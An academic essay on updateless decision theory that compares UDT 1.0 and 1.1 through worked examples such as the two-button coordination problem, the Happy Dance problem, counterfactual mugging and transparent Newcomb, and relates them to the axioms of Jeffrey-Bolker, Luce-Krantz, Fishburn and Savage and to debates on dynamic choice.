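UDT 1.1: π* = the policy π that maximises E(u | π* = π)

EDT would instead maximise E(u | o, and I do a). LessWrong's entry describes UDT 1.0 as EDT with the observations dropped, which is nearly right. The observation is no longer part of the evidence, but it must stay in the description of the response. If the agent can only answer the door after the bell rings, "I answer the door" implies that the bell rang, so an agent that conditioned on it would be updating on the bell. "My response to the bell is to answer the door" is meant to leave open whether the bell rings.

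Demski and colleagues ask us to read π*, wherever it occurs inside an expectation, as a name in the agent's own language for its policy. The agent can use this name before it knows what the policy is, much as a person says "what I'll order tonight" before reading the menu. The formula "π*(bell) = answer" then means roughly "I answer the door if the bell rings", and an agent that has not finished deliberating can be uncertain about that. If we instead substituted the actual policy for π*, and that policy was to answer the door, "π*(bell) = answer" would be a tautology and "π*(bell) = ignore it" a contradiction, so conditioning on either would seem pointless.

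The action on the other side of the equation has to be concrete. The formula inserts a description of each available action, in turn, into the agent's sentence. Demski and colleagues mark these insertions with special quotation marks. For UDT 1.1, the inserted item is a table that lists an action for every observation.

The formulas are also circular, because they define π* using expectations that already contain π*. The agent can avoid this circularity with the technique behind quines, which are programs that print their own source code. A program written this way can contain a full description of itself, so it can reason about "the program with this description" without first running it.

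### Two presses of a button

In 2010 Dai noticed that his original algorithm could fail to coordinate with itself, and he proposed the policy version, UDT 1.1, to fix this. Demski and colleagues illustrate the fault with two buttons. Someone asks an agent to press either a red button or a green one, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing if it presses one of each.

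The agent should obviously press green twice. But suppose its prior gives each press an 80% probability of being red, and treats the two presses as independent:

| Policy (first press, second press) | Prior probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Green, green | 0.04 | $10 |
| Green, red | 0.16 | $0 |
| Red, green | 0.16 | $0 |
| Red, red | 0.64 | $5 |

UDT 1.0 considers the second press by itself. Conditional on pressing green the second time, the agent has a 20% chance of having pressed green the first time, so green has an expected value of $2. Conditional on pressing red, it has an 80% chance of having pressed red before, so red has an expected value of $4, and the agent presses red. The same calculation applies to the first press, so the agent presses red twice and collects $5. Each press confirms the agent's expectation that the other would probably be red. With independent presses, the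 agent presses red twice whenever the prior probability of green is below one third.

UDT 1.1 compares the four payoffs in the table and chooses green both times.

The two versions agree if the prior treats the presses as perfectly correlated, because "green the second time" then implies "green the first time". They also agree if nobody tells the agent which press it is on, because both presses are then responses to the same observation, and UDT 1.0 presses green. But telling the agent that it is on the second press makes the two presses responses to different observations, and the definition of UDT 1.0 does not require the prior to correlate them.

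The other press need not happen. In LessWrong's variant, someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. The agent has to coordinate with a choice it will never make. UDT 1.0 may again choose $10, while UDT 1.1 chooses $20.

Dai's own example is harder to solve using correlation. Omega copies the agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and pays each $10 if one chooses A and the other chooses B. If copy 1 assumes its twin will make the same choice, both options look worthless. If it assumes its twin will make the opposite choice, both look equally good, so it might as well choose A, and copy 2 can reason the same way and also choose A. UDT 1.1 evaluates all four ways of assigning letters to the copies' numbers and finds two tied for best. If both copies break the tie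 by the same fixed rule, they select the same assignment and so choose different letters.

We can describe the difference between the two versions in Jeffrey's terms. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* notes that his theory makes the desirability of any proposition with positive probability an average over a partition, a list of propositions of which exactly one must be true. The agent's possible policies form a partition. So

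E(u | π*(o) = a) = Σ P(π* = π | π*(o) = a) × E(u | π* = π)

where only the policies that assign a to o contribute to the sum. UDT 1.0 ranks these averages, and UDT 1.1 ranks the items that go into them. The weights are the agent's beliefs about how it would behave elsewhere, and a good policy can lose out because the agent thinks it unlikely. LessWrong's entry says that a UDT agent's beliefs about what it will do are an important input to its calculation. They are for UDT 1.0. In UDT 1.1 they drop out once we know what each policy would lead to.

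The example also shows what the special quotation marks are for. Before choosing, the agent expects 0.04 × 10 + 0.64 × 5 = $3.60, which is the value of the trivial statement "my policy is whatever my policy is". If the agent follows UDT 1.0 and presses red twice, the value of its actual policy, written out as a table, is $5. The agent can calculate this value before it knows that the table describes its own behaviour.

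*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) draws the same distinction for agents that act over many time steps, defining an action-evidential value and a policy-evidential value. Dai had described something close to UDT 1.1 in the comments on his 2009 post, where he imagined the agent's creator filling in a table with the best output for every possible input. An ideal S would look up the entry for the input it received. But the creator would use its own decision theory to fill in the table, so a causal decision theorist might fill it in differently from UDT 1.1.

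UDT 1.1 coordinates an agent's choices but takes more computing time than UDT 1.0. An agent with ten on-off sensors can make 1,024 different observations. If two actions are available after each, UDT 1.1 has 2¹⁰²⁴ policies to compare, while UDT 1.0 compares two actions. Demski and colleagues think it infeasible to build a powerful agent that selects every response in one computation, which is one reason they study the conditions under which an agent following UDT 1.0 could trust its other choices.

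### When the axioms hold

UDT 1.1 satisfies the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms if its prior is a coherent probability function that gives every policy a positive probability, and if expected utility is finite. We can show this by starting from the probabilities and utilities and checking each axiom.

First we need a complete algebra without atoms. As in the dart model, we treat two propositions as the same if the difference between them has probability zero. Measure theory then guarantees that the algebra is complete. If it contains atoms, we add a dart throw that affects nothing else, which lets us divide any proposition according to where the dart lands. Each proposition of the form "π* = π" belongs to this algebra and has positive probability, so it differs from the contradiction F and the ranking has to include it.

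Ordering holds because V(X) = E(u | X) is a real number for every X except F, and averaging holds because every proposition left in the ranking has positive probability. Impartiality holds because two propositions that pass the parcel test have the same probability as well as the same desirability, so replacing one with the other in a disjunction with any third proposition that excludes both doesn't change the disjunction's value. Continuity holds because probabilities and expectations converge along a sequence of propositions that widens or narrows towards a limit with positive probability. This convergence requires a countably additive prior, meaning that the probabilities of an infinite list of exclusive propositions add up to the probability of their disjunction.

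So impartiality, which Jeffrey could only justify by its consequences, holds automatically for an agent whose designer supplied the numbers, but positive probabilities for all policies do not. If an agent could make infinitely many different observations and has two actions available after each, it has uncountably many policies, and no probability function can give every one of them a positive probability. For instance, if its prior treats its responses as independent flips of a fair coin, each response has a probability of 1/2 and each complete policy has a probability of zero. UDT 1.0 can still condition on the responses, and Demski and colleagues cite avoiding conditioning on infinite policies as a reason to prefer it.

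When the conditions hold, the weak uniqueness in Bolker's theorem doesn't affect which policy UDT 1.1 chooses, because UDT 1.1 uses only the order of the policies. In the button example, another pair of functions that fits the same ranking raises the probability of pressing green twice from 4% to 6.56% and lowers its desirability from 10 to about 6.1. It also lowers the desirability of pressing red twice from 5 to about 4.4, so green still comes first.

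UDT 1.1 also makes the same choice after a change that does alter the ranking of some propositions. We can change the prior probabilities of the policies in any way that keeps them positive and preserves the probabilities of everything else conditional on each policy. An agent that gives "green both times" a probability of one in a million still chooses it. If the same agent raised its probability of pressing green from 20% to 50% for each press, UDT 1.0 would switch from red to green, while UDT 1.1's choice would stay the same.

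All of this holds for any coherent prior, however strange its conditional probabilities are. Someone who believes a gene causes both smoking and cancer satisfies the axioms, and so does an agent that is wrong about how Omega makes its predictions.

### What "I dance if the money appears" means

The argument above assumed that the algebra contains propositions about policies. But a prior might cover only what the agent observes, what it does and how much utility results, and then it is unclear which proposition means "I would do this if I observed that".

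Demski set out the difficulty in *The Happy Dance Problem*, crediting most of the ideas to Scott Garrabrant. Let M be the proposition that a pile of money appears, and H that the agent does a happy dance. The agent can dance only if the money appears. A standard reading of "if M, then H" in logic textbooks is the material conditional, which means "not M, or H".

On this reading, a response becomes evidence about the observation. Suppose the money has a probability of 1/2, and the agent thinks it would dance with a probability of only 1/10 if it saw the money. The probability that the money appears and the agent doesn't dance is then 0.45. Conditioning on "not M, or H" rules out only that case, leaving 0.5 for no money and 0.05 for money with a dance. The probability of the money therefore falls from 1/2 to 0.05/0.55, or 1/11, as if resolving to dance had made the money much less likely.

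In Demski's problem the error changes what the agent does. The money is worth $1,000, and dancing is embarrassing enough to reduce this to $900. No money is worth $0. The prior gives no money a probability of 0.5, money with a dance 0.4, and money without a dance 0.1. Nothing about the dance affects whether the money appears, so the agent should plan not to dance. With the material conditional, its calculation goes as follows:

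E(u | not M, or H) = 0.4/0.9 × 900 = 400

E(u | not M, or not H) = 0.1/0.6 × 1,000 ≈ 167

The agent plans to dance because its prior made dancing likely, and doing anything unexpected would be evidence against the money being there. With these payoffs and a probability of 1/2 for the money, the agent will dance if its prior probability of dancing when it sees the money is above about 54%.

A commenter objected that an updateless agent would presumably know that it wouldn't dance, so the prior in the example makes no sense. Demski accepted that this was a serious problem with the set-up. One of his replies was that an agent that never updates can't correct poor estimates of its own behaviour. He added that better self-knowledge wouldn't help by itself. The agent would be right about itself whether it started out certain that it would dance or certain that it wouldn't. If it is certain that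 it would dance, dancing is worth 450 and refusing seems to guarantee that there is no money, so it dances. If it is certain that it wouldn't, refusing is worth 500 and dancing seems to guarantee that there is no money, so it refuses.

We could tell the agent, or its designer, to choose the better of these two self-confirming priors. Demski thought this might work, at least superficially, but pointed out that the agent would then be comparing what happens under different priors, and so using more than one probability distribution. I think that reply successfully defends his main point, which is that a distribution over observations and actions doesn't specify what it means to adopt a policy.

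### Garrabrant's alternative

In 2017 Garrabrant had already suggested conditioning on a conditional probability instead of a proposition. To evaluate dancing, the agent makes the smallest change to its distribution that sets P(H | M) to 1.

Which change is smallest depends on how we measure the distance between two distributions. Suppose there are two equally likely observations and two equally likely actions after each, so that each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4. If we require a particular response to the first observation, one combination becomes impossible. Two of the three methods that Garrabrant considered spread its probability evenly over the other three combinations, so the first observation becomes less likely, as it does with the material conditional. The third method gives all of it to the combination of the first observation and the required response, which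 rises to 1/2, so the observations stay equally likely. Garrabrant preferred this method, on the grounds that a choice of action should not change the probability of what the agent observes.

It solves the Happy Dance problem. The probability of the money stays at 1/2 under both policies, so dancing is worth 450 and refusing is worth 500.

But sometimes the choice of response should change the probability of the observation. Suppose a predictor leaves the money only if it foresees that the agent will dance on finding it. This is much like Newcomb's problem with a transparent box. An agent that would dance is then much more likely to find the money, but Garrabrant's method holds that probability fixed and still recommends refusing to dance. He suggested applying the method to every instance of the agent at once, including the one in the predictor's head, so that changing one instance's response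 could change what another observes. The agent would then have to know in advance where all its instances are.

### Policies as separate variables

No other way of adjusting the original distribution could do better in both problems, because that distribution may be the same in each. We can see this by adding a proposition D, "I would dance if I saw the money", which is true or false whether or not the money appears. In the first column of the table, nobody predicts anything and D is independent of the money. In the second, an 80% accurate predictor leaves the money for agents it predicts will dance.

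| | No predictor | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Money, D true (agent dances) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Money, D false (agent doesn't dance) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| No money, D true | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| No money, D false | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| E(u given D) | $450 | $720 |
| E(u given not D) | $500 | $200 |

In both columns, money with a dance has a probability of 0.4, money without one has 0.1, and no money has 0.5. A prior that covers only the money and the dance is therefore the same in both situations, although the agent should refuse in one and dance in the other. The situations differ only in what the agent would have done in the worlds where the money never appears.

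Demski's essay treats D as a basic kind of counterfactual about what the agent's code does on a given input. If D is true and the money appears, the agent dances. Beyond that, D may or may not be correlated with the money. Counterfactuals of this kind concern what the agent would have done after observations it didn't make, whereas those in decision theory usually concern the consequences of actions it didn't take.

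The essay had earlier dismissed a simpler version of the same move as cheating. If we add a variable for the policy and write down the probability of everything given each of its values, we assume we already know how to condition on a policy. Demski conceded that his counterfactuals are almost as mysterious, since they don't explain where the agent's beliefs about the correlation between D and the money come from. He concluded that UDT is hard to define even for an agent with no uncertainty about mathematics.

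Some models supply these beliefs in the problem description. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* draws decision problems as trees whose branches depend on chance, on the player, or on what it calls telepathic robots. A telepathic robot can see what the player would do in a given situation, even if the player never reaches it. Given the player's strategy, the tree determines the probability of every branch, so UDT can calculate each strategy's value. The predictor who leaves money for dancers is a telepathic robot, while the tree for the original Happy Dance problem has chance in the predictor's place.

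*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) includes the agent's decision rule as a variable in a causal diagram, as well as the decision. A predictor that examines the agent then responds to the rule. The paper defines updatelessness as evaluating decision rules without conditioning on the current observation. It uses this term instead of "policy selection" because an agent can select a policy and still update. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that saw heads and evaluated whole policies on its updated beliefs would give the tails branch no weight and refuse to pay. The paper also separates updatelessness from the choice between evidential and causal reasoning, and describes functional decision theory as updatelessness combined with an unusual notion of causality. The formulas of Demski and colleagues combine updatelessness with ordinary conditioning.

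For Dai's agent, a natural candidate for D is "S returns 'dance' on the input 'money'", a statement about a program that is true or false whether or not anyone gives S that input. A predictor that runs a copy of S on that input gets the same answer, so if the agent knows how the predictor works, it knows why D and the money are correlated. In the original Happy Dance problem, the agent knows of no such connection and can treat them as independent. This account explains the correlations better than a bare list of conditional probabilities, provided the agent can assign sensible probabilities to what its own program returns.

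## Observations, and whether branches can be valued separately

An agent that compares whole policies has to consider situations it may never be in. Under most theories of choice, an agent can avoid this by dividing a plan into branches, one for each observation, and finding the best response in each branch separately. If this separability across observations holds, the agent can update on what it sees, ignore the branches that did not happen, and still carry out the best plan. Separability fails when an agent meets the predictor who leaves money for dancers, because what the agent would do on finding the money affects its chance of finding any.

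### Conditional acts

Luce and Krantz built separability into the axioms of *Conditional expected utility* (1971). Their agent ranks conditional acts, which assign consequences only to the states in which some event occurs. If events A and B cannot both occur, we can combine an act on A with an act on B into an act on "A or B".

Peter Fishburn, who later surveyed theories of subjective expected utility, explains the idea with a traveller going from New York to Boston. "Airline 1 in foul weather" and "airline 2 in fair weather" are conditional acts, and joining them gives a plan for both kinds of weather. Suppose she gives foul weather a probability of 0.3 and values the two conditional acts at 6 and 9. The plan is then worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 9 = 8.1. If a third airline is worth 7 in foul weather, she can improve the plan to 8.4 without thinking about fair weather at all. In general:

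u(f on A joined with g on B) = P(A | A or B) × u(f on A) + P(B | A or B) × u(g on B)

Luce and Krantz derived this joining rule from nine axioms. In Fishburn's restatement, three of them require an ordering, rule out infinitely large differences in value, and deal with events of probability zero. The other six are:

- Closure: the ranking includes every join of two conditional acts on exclusive events, and every restriction of a conditional act to a smaller event of positive probability.
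- Averaging: if f on A is exactly as good as g on B, joining them gives something equally good.
- Branch independence: the agent prefers f on A to f′ on A if and only if it still prefers f after joining each of them with the same g on B.
- Comparable differences: if four acts on B are exactly as good as four acts on A, the differences in value between them come in the same order.
- Non-triviality: at least three mutually exclusive events have positive probability, and the agent is not indifferent between all conditional acts.
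- Solvability: for every conditional act, there is an equally good one on every other event of positive probability, and acts of intermediate value exist where the proof needs them.

The resulting P is unique, and u is unique apart from its zero and unit. Given two more axioms, about acts that give the same consequence throughout an event, u(f on A) is the average utility of f's consequences, weighted by their probabilities conditional on A.

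Luce (1972), in *Conditional expected, extensive utility*, conceded that several of the axioms were complex and seemed a bit artificial. He found a shorter proof by assuming that the utility of two consequences together is the sum of their separate utilities. He admitted that this conflicts with the evidence that a second thousand dollars is usually worth less than the first. His revision also gives each conditional act its own value.

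Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, interprets "f on A" as the act f on the hypothesis that the agent has learned A. Luce and Krantz thought some conditional acts were options that themselves limit which events can occur. Spohn rejects this because the agent would then have probabilities for its own acts. On Spohn's interpretation, the joining rule expresses separability across observations. The value of a policy is a weighted average of the values of its responses, with weights that don't depend on the responses.

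### A branch with no value of its own

Counterfactual mugging violates branch independence. Demski and colleagues use smaller stakes than Dai did and assume that Omega predicts perfectly. It asks for $10 on heads, and on tails it pays $100 to an agent that would have handed over the $10. Before the flip, the two policies have these values:

E(u | I would pay on heads) = ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = 45

E(u | I would refuse on heads) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0

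Once the agent has seen heads, paying is worth −10 and refusing is worth 0. EDT and CDT therefore recommend refusing, while UDT recommends paying.

On tails, the agent has nothing to decide and accepts whatever Omega gives it. Luce and Krantz's theory requires a value v for this conditional act. By the joining rule, paying on heads is worth −5 + v/2 overall and refusing is worth v/2, so refusing is better by $5 whatever v is. The correct totals, 45 and 0, would require v to be 100 for an agent that pays and 0 for an agent that refuses. The conditional act on tails therefore has no value until we know what the agent would do on heads.

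We could try describing the conditional acts by what the agent receives instead of what it does. "Receive $100 on tails" and "receive nothing on tails" are then different acts, worth 100 and 0, and the joining rule gives the right totals for both policies. But the closure axiom now requires the agent to rank "refuse on heads and receive $100 on tails", which would be worth 50. With a perfect predictor, no policy can produce that combination. An agent that chose the best act in each branch would choose this one and end up with nothing.

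### A branch whose probability depends on the response

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes breaks the joining rule in a different way. Casper (2020) notes in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that EDT and CDT recommend taking both boxes, because the agent already knows what is in them when it chooses.

Suppose the predictor supplies the million if it expects that the agent, on seeing the million, would leave the thousand behind. Suppose also that it is right 99% of the time, whichever the agent would do. The agent then has four policies:

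| If the million is there | If it is not | Probability of the million | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the million | Take both | 0.99 | $990,010 |
| Take only the million | Take only the empty box | 0.99 | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only the empty box | 0.01 | $10,010 |

Here, unlike in the mugging, the value of a response in one branch does not depend on what the agent would have done in the other. Taking both boxes is worth 1,001,000 if the million is there and 1,000 if it is not, which in each case is 1,000 more than taking one box. Yet the policy of taking both boxes in each branch is worth far less than the best policy, because the agent's response to seeing the million affects how likely the agent is to see it.

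Fishburn points out that Luce and Krantz's branch independence assumes that the probability of A, given A or B, does not depend on which act the agent would perform on A. That assumption fails in this example, but Luce and Krantz's averaging axiom does not need it.

The agent's response to the empty box doesn't affect any of the probabilities, because this predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing the million. An agent that sees an empty box can therefore safely update and take the thousand. Whether an agent can ignore the other branches may differ from one observation to another within the same problem.

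Casper considers this problem equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker. In that problem, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her when they arrive. Once in town, he would be better off not paying, but travellers who would not pay rarely get there.

### Theories that keep each act whole

Other theories of conditional expected utility do without joining different acts. Fishburn's own, which he published in 1973 as *A Mixture-Set Axiomatization of Conditional Subjective Expected Utility*, has the agent rank pairs consisting of an act and an event. The pair (x, A) stands for whatever might happen if the agent does x and A occurs, where x may be a lottery over acts. Apart from ordering and non-triviality, the main axioms are:

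- Mixing: if (x, A) is as good as (z, B), and (y, A) is as good as (w, B), then an even lottery between x and y, given A, is as good as an even lottery between z and w, given B.
- Continuity: the agent's strict preferences survive small changes in the odds of a lottery.
- Averaging: if A and B exclude each other, the value of x given "A or B" lies between its values given A and given B.
- Reversal: for any two exclusive events, some act makes the first better than the second, and some act makes the second better than the first.

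These axioms yield weights for averaging, but the weights need not behave like probabilities. To guarantee that they do, Fishburn adds a condition on three mutually exclusive events A, B and C. If some act makes A and B equally good, some act must make exactly two of the three equally good. The theorem then gives

u(x, A or B) = P(A | A or B) × u(x, A) + P(B | A or B) × u(x, B)

The same act x appears throughout, so we can let x be a whole policy. In counterfactual mugging, the policy of paying is worth −10 on heads, 100 on tails and 45 overall, as the formula requires. The policy of refusing is worth 0 in all three cases. If these are the agent's only policies, the reversal axiom fails, because neither is worth more on heads than on tails. Fishburn accepts that this axiom sometimes fails in realistic situations. Here, adding an ordinary bet on heads would satisfy it.

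But his formula doesn't work for the transparent boxes, because it uses the same P for every act. The million has a probability of 0.99 under some policies and 0.01 under others. Balch and Fishburn proposed a theory in 1974 that removes this restriction. Each act f has its own probabilities for events:

u(f, A or B) = P_f(A | A or B) × u(f, A) + P_f(B | A or B) × u(f, B)

| Theory | What it averages | Whose probabilities | Mugging | Transparent boxes |
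|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luce and Krantz, 1971 | Different acts on different events | The same for all acts | Fails | Fails |
| Fishburn, 1973 | One act across events | The same for all acts | Works | Fails |
| Balch and Fishburn, 1974 | One act across events | Each act has its own | Works | Works |

UDT 1.1 has the structure of the last theory if we replace f with a policy and P_f with the prior conditional on that policy. This loses the practical advantage of Luce and Krantz's theory, which let the traveller improve her plan for foul weather without considering the rest of her plan. Fishburn says that Balch and Fishburn's theory also needs strong structural conditions. An updateless agent whose designer supplies a prior and a utility function can satisfy the formula without those conditions.

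### The sure-thing principle

Luce and Krantz's branch independence resembles Savage's sure-thing principle, so an updateless agent might seem to violate both. Savage's principle requires that if two acts have the same consequences in every state outside some event, the agent's preference between them does not depend on what those shared consequences are.

Suppose Omega rolls a die before flipping its coin. If the die shows six, Omega gives the agent $20 and leaves. Otherwise the mugging goes ahead. The policies of paying and refusing have the same payoff on a six, so the agent can ignore that event when it compares them. Paying is better by 5/6 × $45 = $37.50 in expectation, and this difference would be the same if Omega gave away $500 on a six.

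But the agent can't ignore tails, because the policies have different payoffs there. Each policy is a function from the coin's outcome to dollars. Paying yields −10 on heads and 100 on tails, and refusing yields 0 on both, so Savage's principle doesn't favour either. An updateless agent that ranks such functions by expected utility, with fixed probabilities for the states, obeys the principle, because any payoff that two functions share in a state cancels out of the comparison.

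People often state the principle more loosely. If you would do something on learning that an event had happened, and would also do it on learning that it had not, then you should do it without finding out. With transparent boxes this seems to recommend taking both, since taking both is better by $1,000 whatever the agent sees. The flaw lies in treating the contents of the box as a state with a fixed probability. We can instead use "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" as the states, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 under every policy:

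| | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the million, or both if it is missing | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both in either case | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither policy is better in both states, so the loose principle no longer applies. Savage's own principle holds for these payoff functions, as it does for those in the mugging.

### When updating is harmless

Demski and colleagues give a formula that shows when an updateless agent can behave as if it had updated. Take a list of observations of which the agent will make exactly one. For any proposition φ about its policy,

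E(u | φ) = Σ P(o | φ) × E(u | φ, o), where the sum runs over the observations o

Suppose the agent has just observed o₁, and let φ be "my response to o₁ is a". Two conditions together make updating harmless:

1. The probability of each observation is the same for every available action a.
2. The expected utility given any other observation is also the same for every a.

When we compare two actions a and b, every term in the sum except the one for o₁ then cancels out:

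E(u | response a) − E(u | response b) = P(o₁) × [E(u | response a, o₁) − E(u | response b, o₁)]

P(o₁) is positive, so the action that is better on the prior is also better after updating. Given o₁, "my response to o₁ is a" amounts to "I do a", so UDT 1.0 and EDT make the same choice. For example, the traveller's third airline raises the value of her whole plan by 0.3, and it is better by 1 once she knows that the weather is foul.

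If both conditions hold for every observation, regardless of what the agent would do after other observations, then the best policy combines the best responses to each observation, and UDT 1.1 also agrees with updating. This is why the forecaster in Dai's urn example behaves like a Bayesian. Counterfactual mugging satisfies condition 1, because the coin is fair whatever the agent does, but violates condition 2. Transparent Newcomb violates condition 1 but satisfies condition 2.

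UDT and EDT can agree even when the conditions don't hold exactly. Suppose Omega is an imperfect predictor, and paying on heads raises the chance of the $100 on tails by only 5 percentage points. Condition 2 fails, but the expected gain of ½ × $5 on tails is smaller than the expected cost of ½ × $10 on heads, so UDT refuses to pay, as EDT does. The two would disagree only if paying raised the chance by more than 10 points.

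The conditions must hold according to the agent's prior. In the Happy Dance problem, an agent that treats its responses as material conditionals violates condition 1 even though nobody is predicting what it will do. The formula also requires observations that exclude one another. The two button presses happen in the same history, so "I am on the first press" and "I am on the second press" do not divide the possible histories into mutually exclusive sets.

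### Muggings with a biased coin

Demski and colleagues use two versions of the mugging to show that an agent can update on one piece of information while refusing to update on another. Omega's coin is now biased, and every bias is equally likely. Before the flip that counts, Omega lets the agent watch some demonstration flips.

In Version A, if the final flip lands tails, Omega considers what the agent would have done on heads after seeing the same demonstration flips. Suppose these flips have led the agent to give heads a probability p. Resolving to pay is then worth

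−10p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 110p

This is positive when p is less than 10/11. If every bias is equally likely at the start, then after n heads and no tails, the next flip has probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. After eight heads, p is 9/10 and paying is worth $1. After nine, p is 10/11 and the agent is indifferent. After ten, p is 11/12 and paying is worth about −$0.83, so the agent refuses.

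The agent in Version A updates on the demonstration flips but not on the final flip. What it would do after one series of demonstration flips doesn't affect its payoff after any other series or how likely each series is, so both conditions hold for the demonstration flips. They fail for the final flip, as they do in the ordinary mugging.

In Version B, Omega considers every series of demonstration flips the agent might have seen. If the final flip lands tails, Omega pays the $100 with probability equal to the total probability that the agent would have paid. Resolving to pay after ten heads out of ten therefore improves the agent's prospects even when the demonstration flips come out differently.

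Suppose Omega weights each series by its probability before any flips. Ten heads in a row have a probability of 1/11, and eleven have a probability of 1/12. Resolving to pay after ten heads has an expected cost of 1/12 × $10, or about $0.83. It also raises the chance of receiving the $100 by 1/11 if the final flip lands tails, which has a prior probability of 1/2. The expected gain is therefore 1/2 × 1/11 × $100, or about $4.55, so the agent should pay.

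With the weights we have just used, the evidence still matters in Version B, because evidence of a bias towards heads makes it more likely that the agent will have to hand over the $10. Demski and colleagues are therefore not quite right to conclude that the evidence is irrelevant and that the agent treats the final flip as if the coin were fair. Resolving to pay after a given series is worth 50 − 10p per unit of that series' prior probability. This is at least 40, so the agent always pays at these stakes. If Omega asked for $60, the value would be 50 − 60p, and the agent would pay only when p was below 5/6.

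The evidence is exactly irrelevant if Omega weights each series by its probability given that the final flip lands heads. For each series, resolving to pay is then worth $45 times that series's weight. So the details of Omega's procedure can determine which evidence an updateless agent should act on.

### Plans that agents make and abandon

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) discusses people whose choices each seem to serve their concerns well but together serve them badly. Economists have studied such cases using decision trees and two principles. Dynamic consistency requires an agent to keep preferring the plan it ranked best at the start. Consequentialism, in the economists' sense, requires an agent at any point in the tree to consider only what can still happen from there.

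An agent that maximises expected utility and updates by conditioning satisfies both principles in an ordinary decision tree. Each path's payoff depends only on that path, and the agent's choices don't affect the probabilities at chance points, so the two conditions for harmless updating hold. Peter Hammond used principles of this kind to argue for the axioms of expected utility, including independence.

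Mark Machina replied in 1989 that people whose preferences violate independence can carry out their plans if they give up consequentialism and let risks they have already faced affect their later choices. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather flip a coin than give the treat to either child outright. The coin favours her daughter. Her son points out that she still prefers a coin flip to giving his sister the treat, and asks her to flip again. She refuses because he has already had his chance. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, revisit the debate about the dynamic consistency of preferences for fairness like hers.

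UDT also keeps dynamic consistency and gives up consequentialism, but for a different reason. The mother cares about how her daughter came to have the treat, whereas the agent in counterfactual mugging cares only about money, and its preferences over payoffs satisfy independence. The branches can't be valued separately because Omega's payment on tails depends on what the agent would do on heads. An ordinary decision tree, in which each payoff depends only on the path to it, can't represent that dependence.

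In *The Logic of Planning*, Rothfus observes that philosophers have mostly studied arguments like Hammond's in frameworks like Savage's, and he applies them to Jeffrey's. Jeffrey's agent ranks propositions, so we have to say which proposition a plan is. *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice* (Huttegger and Rothfus 2021) uses Richard Bradley's extension of Jeffrey's theory, in which a plan is a kind of conditional, and interprets dynamic consistency as a constraint on how an agent values conditionals at different times. In UDT, a plan is a proposition of the form "π* = π".

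Jeffrey's axioms don't ensure that an agent will carry out its plans, because they constrain its ranking at any one time but not how its rankings at different times should relate. Before the flip, an agent that follows EDT ranks "my policy is to pay on heads" above "my policy is to refuse". After seeing heads, it ranks "I refuse" above "I pay". Each ranking comes from a coherent probability function and satisfies ordering, averaging, impartiality and continuity.

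Wolfgang Schwarz calls a plan choosable if it would be rational to choose it from a list of all possible plans, and implementable if the agent could rationally do what it requires at each point. He applies these terms to sequences of choices between which the agent learns nothing relevant about the world, but we can extend them to cases in which it does. For EDT, paying Omega is then choosable but not implementable. UDT 1.1 makes every choosable plan implementable, because it evaluates actions only as parts of plans.

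### Paying once the coin has landed

Many people find it irrational to pay Omega after seeing heads. The agent knows that the coin has landed and that it will never receive the $100. Paying $10 benefits nobody it cares about, and the $45 was the expected value of a gamble that is now over.

Defenders of UDT again appeal to what the agent would have wanted to commit to before the flip. Agents that would pay do better on average than agents that would refuse, and an agent that follows UDT gets this advantage without a way to bind itself. Demski and colleagues compare the rule to utilitarianism applied to an agent's possible selves. The self that sees heads gives up $10 because another self, equally likely on the prior, gains $100.

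This reply won't persuade a critic who judges an act by what it achieves in the actual situation. The critic can agree that it was good to be the kind of agent that pays, just as causal decision theorists can agree that it is good to be disposed to one-box, and still think paying is a mistake. The critic can also ask why the self that sees heads should make a sacrifice for one that doesn't exist. Casper assesses decision theories by whether an agent that maximises utility would want to commit to them in advance, but acknowledges that people disagree about what it means for a decision theory to behave optimally. His criterion implies that the agent should pay. The failure of the joining rule doesn't settle the dispute, because the critic can accept that the policy's value isn't an average of separate branch values and still hold that only the value in the present branch matters.

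Suppose one country tries to deter another from attacking by threatening retaliation that would be costly for both. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent following CDT or EDT can't make this threat credible, because once attacked, it would choose not to retaliate. An updateless agent would retaliate if that policy looked best on its prior, and a rival that could predict this might never attack. But if the rival attacked anyway, the agent would retaliate even though doing so could no longer deter that attack.

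The disagreement about the mugging is narrower if Omega makes its prediction by running a copy of the agent on the input "heads". The agent then receives that input in two cases, as the real agent after heads and as the copy after tails, so it can't infer from the input how the coin landed. If it considers the two cases equally likely and cares only about the real agent's money, paying is worth $45 even after updating, and EDT recommends it too. If Omega instead works out the answer from the source code without running it, an agent that sees heads knows how the coin landed, and the objection applies in full.

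## Predictions, and whether states are independent of acts

With transparent boxes, the agent's policy affects what it is likely to see. In the original Newcomb's problem, the agent sees nothing informative before it acts, but its choice is still correlated with the prediction. This correlation alone is a problem for Savage's rule, which uses the same state probabilities for every act. Using the same probabilities is reasonable only under act-state independence, the assumption that the state of the world does not depend on which act the agent chooses.

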